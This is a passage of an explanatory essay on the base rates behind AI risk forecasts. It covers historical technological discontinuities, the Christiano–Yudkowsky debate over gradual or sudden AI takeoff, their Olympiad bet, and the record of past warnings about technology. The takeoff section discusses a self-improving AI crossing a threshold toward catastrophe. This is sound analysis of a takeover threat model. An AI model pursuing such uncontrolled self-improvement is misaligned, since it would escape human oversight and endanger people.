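Someone who had followed the range and speed of aircraft separately could have seen that jump coming. Grace makes a similar point about the intercontinental missile of 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to get to another continent it has to reach a speed of about 7,000 knots. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, and an observer could have predicted that the first rocket to cross the ocean would be much faster than any plane.

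### Ten events in 38 trends

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that caused a large, robust jump in at least one of them.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
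| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

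Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one such jump. Jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1 percent per trend per year and accounted for an average of 14 percent of a trend's total progress. Another 53 events caused smaller or less clear-cut jumps.

Some famous inventions are not among the jumps the group found. Penicillin caused no jump in any measure of syphilis that the group checked. The real price of books fell sharply after the printing press, but it had fallen about as sharply not long before, probably because paper replaced parchment. Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years, although both sets of data end before the rise of large language models.

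The 32 percent is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps and offered a bounty for suggestions. It treats the figure as a rough upper bound on how often similar trends jump, partly because some records were short and the group may have missed jumps at other times. The yearly rate also depends on the averaging method. Pooling the years from all the trends gives about 0.02 percent a year instead of 0.1, because a few ancient records add thousands of years with hardly any data.

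The choice of curve can matter even more. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it 400 years ahead of the past trend if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But British warships had been growing along a steeper curve that, if extended, would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

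These base rates describe jumps in capability and don't directly measure harm. Nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them made a worldwide disaster possible, while the *Great Eastern* was mostly a financial failure. A technology could also do enormous harm while improving at a steady rate. Estimating the probability of disaster from these figures would require knowing how often jumps lead to disasters and how often disasters happen without them, and AI Impacts didn't study either.

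### After the jump

A jump often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one of those changes coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it is real, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect progress to stay fast instead of returning to the old pace.

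Part of the pattern may come from the way AI Impacts measured jumps. If progress becomes ten times faster and the next record comes 12 years later, that record will represent 120 years of progress at the old rate. It will count as a jump of 108 years even if nothing sudden happened. The pattern also has clear exceptions. Egyptian builders went from the 62.5 metres of the Pyramid of Djoser to 146.5 metres in about a century, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years after that.

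### A sample that didn't look for jumps

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had separately checked AI Impacts' work on ships, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. He read about each one, mostly in its Wikipedia entry, and judged whether it had ever made a sudden leap. He thought that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24 percent) had leaps he called big.

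Sempere guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 technologies in 50, or roughly 10 percent, with a large and robust jump. Among the technologies with big jumps, excluding printing, the first big jump came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. He therefore estimated that a technology prone to big jumps has about a 1 percent chance of one each year. Multiplying that by the 10 percent gives 0.1 percent a year for technologies in general.

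AI Impacts had arrived at the same number, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on Sempere's guess of one third. Without that guess, his method would give 0.24 percent.

For AI, he raised the figures to a 30 percent chance of a large and robust jump at some point and, if AI is the kind of technology that jumps, about a 2 percent chance each year. Multiplied together, these give 0.6 percent a year. He said he had not made this adjustment in a principled way. One reason he gave for raising the figures was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a discontinuity. Others disputed that, because OpenAI had built GPT-3 to test whether a known relation between model size and performance would continue to hold, and it did.

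Sempere acknowledged that his method relied heavily on his own judgment, and that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them. He first explained the leap in printing as Europeans applying a Chinese technique to a simpler alphabet. A commenter pointed out that Gutenberg had almost certainly developed his method independently, and Sempere marked the explanation as probably wrong. A researcher from AI Impacts objected that some entries on the list, such as robotics, cover dozens of technologies, so a jump somewhere in such a broad field is weak evidence of how often any one technology jumps.

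Another critic accepted 24 percent as a reasonable chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history. But the argument about AI mostly concerns a jump around the time AI reaches human-level ability, and the chance of a jump at that particular point must be lower. The critic also expected fewer surprises in a field where so many people are already trying hard. Few people had been working on some of Sempere's cases, such as powered flight.

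Powered flight is also hard to count because it was the first of its kind. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) excludes such firsts, since every measure that starts at zero has one. The first scooter of a new model, for example, would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters. AI Impacts argues that if a first mattered, it should also cause a jump in some broader measure that people were already improving, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The group knew of no compelling reason to expect a large jump in AI more than in other technologies, though it considered the question open.

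### One measure or twenty

Suppose we accept the rate of 0.1 percent a year. The chance that one particular measure makes a large, robust jump within ten years is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1 percent

Now suppose that AI has 20 separate abilities, such as hacking, persuasion or designing viruses, and that a jump in any one of them would matter. If they jump independently, the chance of at least one jump is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 percent

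Two people can therefore start from the same AI Impacts rate and reach estimates that differ by a factor of 18. One considers a single broad quantity, such as AI's contribution to the economy, and concludes that jumps are too rare to worry about. The other thinks that a jump in any of several abilities could be dangerous and that nobody knows which it will be. They disagree about how many abilities matter, and data on past technologies such as bridges and explosives can't resolve that disagreement.

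The 18 percent is probably too high for 20 abilities that developers care about. Abilities can jump together, as when the 1919 flight set records for moving both passengers and weapons. If all 20 always jumped together, the chance would fall to 1 percent. Grace also found that jumps were most common in features that were not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Such features averaged 4.6 jumps of all kinds per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. With AI Impacts' lower rate of 0.02 percent a year, the chance for 20 independent abilities is only about 4 percent.

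But measuring jumps in years sets a very high bar in a fast-moving field. METR's time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. If a company released a model tomorrow with a horizon of 12,000 hours instead of 12, that thousandfold leap would equal only ten doublings, or slightly under six years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate discontinuity. A jump of a century would take 171 doublings. So a low base rate for century-sized jumps gives little reassurance about the much smaller ones that would already alarm people.

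### Smooth on the chart

One critic of these studies argued that almost anything can seem continuous if researchers look hard enough. Coronavirus cases, for example, rose along a smooth curve. European ships also grew gradually over centuries, but the Aztecs had not been following that trend, so its gradual pace did not help them. The critic thought it more useful to ask whether the effects came too suddenly for governments and other large groups to adjust their decisions.

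Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, although researchers can measure it only vaguely. The year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Anyone who later found the right measure would see that the AI had improved at the same rate throughout.

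Similarly, OpenAI's GPT language models mostly continued the existing trend on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. But the writer Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 also gained abilities that no one had predicted from its perplexity. Researchers could not tell in advance which abilities would come with a given perplexity score.

The historical record still has some use despite this objection, but a smooth trend is reassuring only if we know how the measured quantity relates to the effects we care about. People could have predicted the Atlantic crossing from the range of aeroplanes because they knew how wide the ocean was.

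### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Alexander was summarising a dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, over whether AI would transform the world gradually or all at once. Christiano expected gradual change. Specifically, he predicted that world economic output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He reasoned that before anyone can build an impressive machine, someone can usually build a slightly worse one that is still valuable. Companies would therefore build and sell the worse one first, which would give the world some warning. He gave sudden change about a one-in-three chance.

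Yudkowsky replied that a slightly worse version can have hardly any effect. His main example was human evolution. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, but humans took over the planet. He also used the example of a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each fission triggers 0.999 further fissions on average, but keeps growing if each triggers 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its starting size, while the second has grown about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself might cross a similar threshold.

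Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so those abilities could be far below what was possible and then improve very fast. He argued that AI companies are trying to make their products useful and would not pass up such an easy improvement. He also expected to see AIs that were mediocre at improving AI before any that were great at it. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but thought the gap might be a month, or even an hour.

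The historical cases give some support to both Yudkowsky, who could point to nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers, and Christiano, who could point to the smooth history of chess programs. Steady progress can produce a jump when it crosses a threshold, as it did with the bomb and the Atlantic flight. But such jumps are uncommon, and someone who predicts one for AI needs a reason to expect a threshold. Alexander made roughly this argument when he sided mostly with Christiano. He wrote that after a thousand miles of gentle slope, it takes more evidence to expect a huge cliff just out of view than to expect more slope.

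Christiano offered to predict any quantity that Yudkowsky cared about, including jobs and money. They still had trouble finding a bet, because Yudkowsky also expected ordinary measures to grow steadily until shortly before a catastrophe. If Yudkowsky was right, the evidence against Christiano might come too late for anyone to use.

### The Olympiad odds

The two did find one measurable disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students write full proofs for six problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Christiano separately gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests.

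In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which is usually the hardest (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Christiano confirmed that the prediction of a gold medal had come true.

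Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so by Bayes' rule it favours him by a likelihood ratio of 2. Someone who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Christiano had worked this out in advance, but he agreed with readers who thought a doubling was too much, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had considered the question very carefully.

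Their bet was a better test of how fast AI would improve than of how smoothly. Christiano had said beforehand that AI theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and had received little investment from companies, so a gold medal would be weak evidence about progress in fields where many people were already working. He still thought it might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent.

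The medal was less of a surprise by the time it came. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that AI systems were already performing at about that level. Two months before the medal, Google had announced that its system had solved a fairly hard problem from the American olympiad. The result was therefore very surprising by the odds given in 2022 but a modest step from the systems of May 2025, which is consistent with steady progress that was faster than expected.

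A year later, an AI solved the sixth problem as well. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored 42 out of 42. That was seven points above the previous year's best AI score, but a perfect score doesn't measure how much harder a problem the model could have solved.

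## How often have warnings about new technology been right?

Past trends and jumps help to forecast what a technology will be able to do. They don't tell us how often people who feared a new technology turned out to be right, and sceptics about AI usually answer "hardly ever". An ideal test would sort every new technology by whether anyone credibly warned about it and whether it then did serious harm:

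| | Serious harm followed | No serious harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | True warning (a missed warning if people ignored it) | False alarm, or a harm that precautions prevented |
| Nobody warned | Surprise | Uneventful technology |

The maker of a medical device can fill in all four cells. *The False Alarm Conundrum*, an article on the Apple Watch's heart monitor, uses the example of 1,000 people under 55, two of whom have atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat. The watch will almost certainly catch both, but if it wrongly flags 1 percent of the healthy wearers, about 10 of its 12 alarms will be false. The alarms are still informative, like those of the hypothetical engineers in the first section, but this becomes clear only when one counts the 988 healthy people whom the watch correctly did not flag.

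Historians of technology are in a worse position. They can find old warnings in newspapers and journals, but the top right cell mixes mistaken warnings with warnings that prevented harm. They can look for surprises by starting from known disasters, but with hindsight they will nearly always find someone who had said something that looks like a warning. Nobody keeps a list of the technologies that worried no one and did no harm. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten also suggested that people remember experts who were humiliatingly wrong better than experts who prevented a disaster, and remember disasters that no expert foresaw least of all.

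### Thirty-one health scares

Only the top row has a reasonable count. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book of the same name by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who studied 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. He didn't choose the cases to suit a conclusion, because another researcher, Edward Lawless, had picked them in the 1970s. Scientists had since learned much more about many of them.

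That is 58 percent, far more than "hardly ever". But these warnings had been prominent enough to become public controversies, and they concerned limited harms, such as a drug that injures babies or a pesticide that might cause cancer. Their record is therefore weak evidence about forecasts that civilisation will end.

Mazur also found that warnings were more often right when the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from a government agent or a citizens' group, and when there were few other health scares at the time. Hyped warnings were neither more nor less likely to be right. These are only tendencies, and Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT was an exception. She wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and her readers still remembered recent alarms about contaminated cranberries and the drug thalidomide.

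### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction and concluded that four really were. Hansen and Tickner published the full list in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency. The agency's first volume on the subject had covered only missed warnings. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions, but no suitable ones emerged.

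The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a few books, written mostly by critics of regulation. The researchers then checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. If there were none, they used reviews by national agencies or, failing that, journal articles.

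A case had to meet two conditions to count as a false alarm. Regulators must have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. The 88 cases came out like this:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
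| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precautions would bring risks of their own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The most expensive of the four began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a flu virus similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. One of them died. As far as flu experts knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million of 200 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because more vaccinated people were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came. The experts had in effect taken an outside view with a base rate of 100 percent,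 but their reference class probably left out new strains that died out before anyone noticed them.

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, causes bladder cancer in rats, so in 1977 American regulators required a warning label. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind those cancers doesn't operate in people. American regulators also delayed approvals of food irradiation for many years, although reviewers kept finding irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to destroy much of the harvest again. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because of the weather. Two of the four false alarms were about diseases, not new technology.

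The 88 cases were all alleged false alarms, not a sample of warnings in general, so the 4 accepted as false alarms don't imply a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The definition also keeps the number of accepted cases small. For example, the warning that the MMR vaccine causes autism doesn't count, even though large studies found no link, because health agencies never restricted the vaccine. Excluding it makes sense when measuring whether regulators overreact, but it was a false alarm by the standard of whether warnings come true.

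The share of false warnings depends heavily on how such cases are counted. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner settled as either real or false, 4 were false, or 13 percent. If the 11 cases on which regulators never acted were all false too, the share would be 15 of 43, or 35 percent. If all the unsettled cases were also false, it would be 47 of 75, or 63 percent. None of these figures is a rate for warnings in general, since critics of regulation supplied most of the list.

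The study does show that published lists of false alarms are unreliable, because critics had included asbestos in schools, lung cancer from second-hand smoke and the destruction of the ozone layer. Hansen and Tickner also concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but their data can't support this because they didn't collect and test missed warnings in the same way.

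Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, thought the count was an excellent idea but objected to how the researchers had done it. He said they had called highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and treated statistical associations as causes. For example, they had taken an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the fear of dioxin was justified. By these criteria, even a nonexistent risk could count as real, which would explain why the researchers found so few false alarms.

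Hansen and his co-authors published a response in the same journal. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner grant that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but say the large number of cases makes them confident in the main result. This only partly answers Cox, who alleged a bias in one direction. A large sample reduces the effect of random mistakes but does not remove that kind of bias.

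Mazur's cases suggest that whether a warning counts as a false alarm depends heavily on who judges it. Hansen and Tickner attributed seven of the cases in their table to his book and accepted none of the seven as a false alarm. They classed two, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, as real risks. Resources for the Future calls the cranberry scare of 1959 a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner consider the evidence unsettled.

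### Disasters that did not arrive

Forecasts of general disaster have a much worse record than warnings about particular products. The best-known failure came from Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, who wrote in 1967 that vast famines would come "sometime between 1970 and 1985" (Washington Examiner, *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026*). In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s alone, "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now" (reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project, *The battle to feed humanity is over*, 2026).

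World population has since grown from about 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion, while famine deaths and undernourishment rates have fallen. Particle.news' *Paul R. Ehrlich Dies at 93, Leaving a Polarizing Population Legacy* lists the usual explanations: the high-yielding crops of the Green Revolution, more trade in food and faster help in emergencies. The World Hunger Education Service's *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away* defends Ehrlich, pointing out that famines continued in Ethiopia, Cambodia, Yemen and elsewhere, and that over 300 million young children have died of malnutrition since the book came out. Those deaths are a catastrophe, but Ehrlich had predicted that the world's death rate would rise substantially, and it didn't. Demsas's *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) still credits him with making predictions specific enough to check.

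In 1980 Ehrlich also made a bet with the economist Julian Simon, who didn't believe that resources were running out. Simon would pay the difference if the inflation-adjusted price of a chosen set of metals rose over the next ten years, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price fell. The price fell, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon $576.07, according to Particle.news' *Paul R. Ehrlich Dies at 93*. The bet was a fair test of whether those metals would become scarcer in the 1980s, but a poor test of anything broader, because metal prices swing widely and a bet starting in another year might have gone the other way.

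The physicist Heinz von Foerster made nearly the opposite mistake from Ehrlich's. As DeGeurin (2026) recounts in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, von Foerster and his co-authors correctly expected human ingenuity to keep most people fed. They therefore thought population growth would keep accelerating until the number of people became infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. When that day came last month, there were about 8.3 billion people. The population's growth rate had peaked only a few years after their paper appeared. One curve in the *AI 2027* forecast is of the same kind as theirs and also reaches infinity on a definite date.

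Peak oil was a forecast that oil production would soon reach a maximum and then decline, severely damaging economies that run on oil. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American output would peak by about 1970, and it did. Other forecasters applied similar reasoning to the whole world and expected a peak by about 2010. But high prices made it profitable to extract oil from shale, American output passed its old peak in 2018, and world output kept rising. Hubbert had been right about the oil that companies could reach at the time, but the later forecasters didn't allow for a new method of production. Defenders of trend lines think people who predict that chips will stop improving make the same mistake.

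### Russell's odds

The philosopher Bertrand Russell's warnings are harder to judge because he usually gave odds. In 1952, according to the newspaper report *Prospects of Peace*, he put the odds of another world war at six to four on, or 60 percent. The International Socialist Review (1958) reprinted a news agency's report that he gave humanity an even chance of lasting 40 years. At a rally in Trafalgar Square in October 1961, he said that it would take luck for anyone there to survive the next twelve months. When Playboy's interviewer reminded him of this in *Bertrand Russell* (1963), he answered that they had indeed been extremely lucky, then put the odds at three to one against the human race surviving the century.

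An even chance of survival over 40 years implies a risk of about 1.7 percent a year, and odds of three to one against surviving until 2000 imply about 3.7 percent. Both are alarming, but far below the risk he described to the crowd in Trafalgar Square. The prediction in his speech proved badly wrong within a year. The 1963 forecast did less badly because it left a 25 percent chance of survival. Its Brier score is 0.56, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecast of 50 percent would have received.

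Either the risk was lower than Russell thought or the world got lucky. He may also have overestimated what a nuclear war would do. In the same interview he estimated that it would kill at least half the people of America and Russia and everyone in Western Europe and Britain, which would be an immense loss but not human extinction.

### Two ways to read the record

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay in Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that these forecasts follow a single pattern. Thinkers argue, often correctly, that something would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then argue, on much weaker grounds, that it will happen within a decade or two. Journalists and activists drop the caveats, and after 20 or 30 years people lose interest. He considers AI the latest example, but still thinks people should judge each forecast on its technical merits.

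The essay's earliest popular example is the fear, after the First World War, that modern weapons would destroy civilisation. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Bombers did flatten cities in the Second World War, but Landau-Taylor notes that the war killed about 7 percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, fought with pikes and muskets. Baldwin correctly predicted terrible harm but overestimated its scale, so his warning can't be neatly classed as right or wrong.

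In 2025 a writer worried about AI read the record the other way, concluding that in past scares either the experts were not worried or nobody credible was predicting the end of the world. An investor had said that people once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world, but the writer looked for such people and found none. Some Victorian doctors had feared that jolting trains would drive passengers mad. New Yorkers had feared the electric wires above their streets, with good reason after one killed a lineman. In 2008 a few laypeople thought that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists had checked and agreed that it was safe.

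The writer also asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already proved wrong. No reply contained one, though fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the writer's followers were mostly sympathetic. The closest were calls for strict rules on models that later proved harmless, but someone can support a precaution without thinking disaster is likely.

Each essay leaves out the cases that would most weaken its argument. The 2025 essay doesn't discuss Ehrlich, an established scientist who predicted mass death and was wrong. Landau-Taylor considers only threats to civilisation, so he leaves out the warnings about asbestos and tobacco smoke that came true. A record of all warnings would include both sets of cases. Working out how often warnings about dangers like AI have been right requires a separate argument about which of those cases resemble AI.

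### Warnings that may have worked

Landau-Taylor counts the replacement of the gases that damaged the ozone layer among the problems that industrial society proved able to solve. Others would count it as a warning that worked. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported severe losses over Antarctica each spring, and two years later governments agreed to cut production. Scientists observed the damage before that agreement, so the evidence that the danger was real doesn't rest on the chemists' prediction alone.

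The year-2000 bug is harder to judge. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and programmers feared that these programs would fail or produce nonsense in January 2000. Companies and governments spent years and billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong, and many people remember the bug as a false alarm.

One way to test the Y2K warnings is to look at businesses that made no repairs. One commenter at Astral Codex Ten had expected serious damage because roughly half of small businesses had done nothing, and was surprised that they came through so well. That suggests the danger was smaller than people feared. But another commenter proposed that small firms mostly used standard software, which the suppliers had already fixed. If so, those firms still benefited from repairs, and their experience doesn't show what would have happened without any.

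The Y2K bug prompted two different forecasts. Programmers said that systems would fail unless they were repaired, a claim that is hard to disprove now. In late 1999 some people were still predicting disaster because they thought the repairs had failed or come too late, and they were plainly wrong.

Many warnings are conditional in this way, and one can work out the overall probability of harm as follows:

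P(harm) = P(no action) × P(harm if no action) + P(action) × P(harm if action)

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of disaster at 50 percent if nobody acts and 2 percent if people do, and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that they will act. The overall probability of disaster is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.068, or about 7 percent. If people act and nothing goes wrong, the outcome is evidence only about the 2 percent figure. Judging the 50 percent figure takes other evidence, such as early damage or what happened in places that took no precautions.

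That evidence is clear for the swine flu of 1976. The virus didn't reappear anywhere in the world that winter, even in countries without mass vaccination, so the vaccination of 40 million Americans doesn't explain why there was no epidemic. The Green Revolution was the sort of effort that might have made a conditional warning look wrong, but Ehrlich can't defend his forecast that way because he had written that no crash programme could prevent the famines.

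A forecaster who wants credit for a prevented disaster should state in advance the conditions under which it would occur. Otherwise the warning can be counted as a success whether or not the disaster happens.

### Forecasts that nobody could look back on

Every past forecast of human extinction has failed, but we could not have observed anything else, because nobody would be alive if one had come true. We would therefore see the same record of failure whether the forecasters were good or bad. This is an observer selection effect, in which the evidence we can see depends on our being here to see it.

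People disagree about how much this selection effect matters. In 1963, Russell put the chance of human extinction by 2000 at 75 percent. If an optimist had put it at 5 percent, the ordinary use of Bayes' rule would count survival in the optimist's favour by a likelihood ratio of 0.95 to 0.25, or 3.8. But those who think the selection effect matters a lot will object that anyone checking the forecasts in 2000 was certain to find that humanity had survived, whoever was right. On that view the ratio is 1 and survival is no evidence for either forecast.

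The philosopher John Leslie's firing-squad story shows what seems wrong with that conclusion. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and he survives. He could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, people alive in 1963 had no guarantee of seeing the year 2000, so surviving until then gave them some evidence about the danger they had faced.

One can also imagine 100 planets with Russell's level of risk and 100 with the optimist's. After 37 years, 25 of the dangerous planets and 95 of the safer ones still have people on them. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on should think it 95/120, or 79 percent, likely to be a safer one, which is the same answer as ordinary Bayesian reasoning gives. Those who reject this answer reply that there is only one Earth, not a set of planets we might have come from, and that only survivors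 would be asking the question under either hypothesis.

The Bayesian answer seems better for someone who lived through the period, since she could have made the forecast beforehand and then waited to see what happened. It is less clearly better for people born afterwards, who would not exist if the disaster had happened.

Even on the ordinary view, a run of failed extinction forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. If ten independent dangers each had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all ten would still be about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰). The same run would be strong evidence against forecasters who had said 75 percent each time, because if they were right, the chance of surviving all ten would be about one in a million. In practice the dangers aren't independent. Russell's repeated warnings, for example, were mostly about the same possible war.

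The selection effect also doesn't apply to forecasts of disasters that would leave many survivors. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, as Ehrlich predicted, billions of others would have been alive to say that he was right.

### Near misses and smaller accidents

Survivors can also study near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy at one stage put the odds of nuclear war at "somewhere between one-in-three and even", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012). His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said long afterwards that they had come very close to war without realising it. If they were right, the odds Russell gave in 1963 look less foolish than the following decades without nuclear war would suggest.

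But Kennedy's figure was a personal impression, and he had no record of similar crises to check it against. Such odds also can't have applied very often. If each crisis carried a one-in-three chance of war, the world would have had only a 13 percent chance of avoiding war in five crises.

The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes another way war could start, in which a faulty warning leads one side to raise its readiness, the other side detects this and responds, and the response seems to confirm the original warning. American systems produced many false alarms, but their number alone doesn't measure the risk. A false alarm that an officer dismisses after a second look is partly evidence that the checks work, though it is more worrying if only one check was left.

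In the Canadian Pugwash Group's *Interview with Alan Phillips on ending launch on warning*, Phillips said that 40 years without an accidental nuclear war suggests the probability isn't high but doesn't prove it. He thought nobody could calculate the odds, because such an accident might happen in a way no one had foreseen.

Smaller accidents can provide a better test, because people survive to count them. Hansen and Tickner report that an official American study in 1975 put the chance of a nuclear accident like Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year. The study had left out human error. The Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. Over four years, 50 reactors would have had a 55 percent chance of at least one such accident at the higher rate and a 0.8 percent chance at the lower, so this single accident, which killed nobody immediately, favoured the higher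 rate by about 70 to 1.

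## Which past cases should advanced AI be compared with?

Engineers can estimate how often nuclear reactors fail by counting accidents at other reactors, but advanced AI has no such obvious set of predecessors. A forecaster could compare it with earlier inventions that people feared, with wars and epidemics, or with the arrival of an intelligent new species, and the base rates in these classes differ enormously. This is the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability seems to depend on which one the forecaster picks.

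Narrowing a group of past cases makes them more like the case being forecast but leaves fewer of them to count. Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, gives the example of forecasting how long Kim Jong Un, the leader of North Korea, will live. Kim was then 37, and men in his country live to 68 on average. His brother had died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Perhaps the right comparison is with dictators of small countries, or with dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi died violently after giving up his nuclear programme. Kim is the only member of that last group.

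The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this difficulty arises for versions of all the main definitions of probability, including probability as a degree of belief, although many people see it as a problem only for those who define probability as a frequency. He split the problem in two. The first part is what an event's probability is, and he answers that probabilities are always conditional. There would be no unconditional probability that Kim reaches 70, only the probability given that he is a North Korean man, or given that he is a dictator, and so on. The second part is which of these probabilities to rely on when making a decision, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

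Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers, for example, can check whether its forecasts are accurate among young drivers, city drivers and young city drivers, and correct them where they aren't. There are too few advanced AIs to check forecasts about them this way.

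### One question, several classes

Take the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, combined lists of the deadliest wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and systems of forced labour. He found 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade, or about 2 percent a year. The chance of at least one in 75 years is then

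1 − 0.98⁷⁵ ≈ 78 percent

Steinhardt also found that the frequency of these events was roughly inversely proportional to the share of humanity they killed. Events killing 10 percent came about a tenth as often as those killing 1 percent, at 0.2 percent a year, which gives a 14 percent chance of one over 75 years. Extending the rule to the death of everyone would give about 1.5 percent over the same period, but the list contains no such event, and the rule fails for events that killed less than 1 percent.

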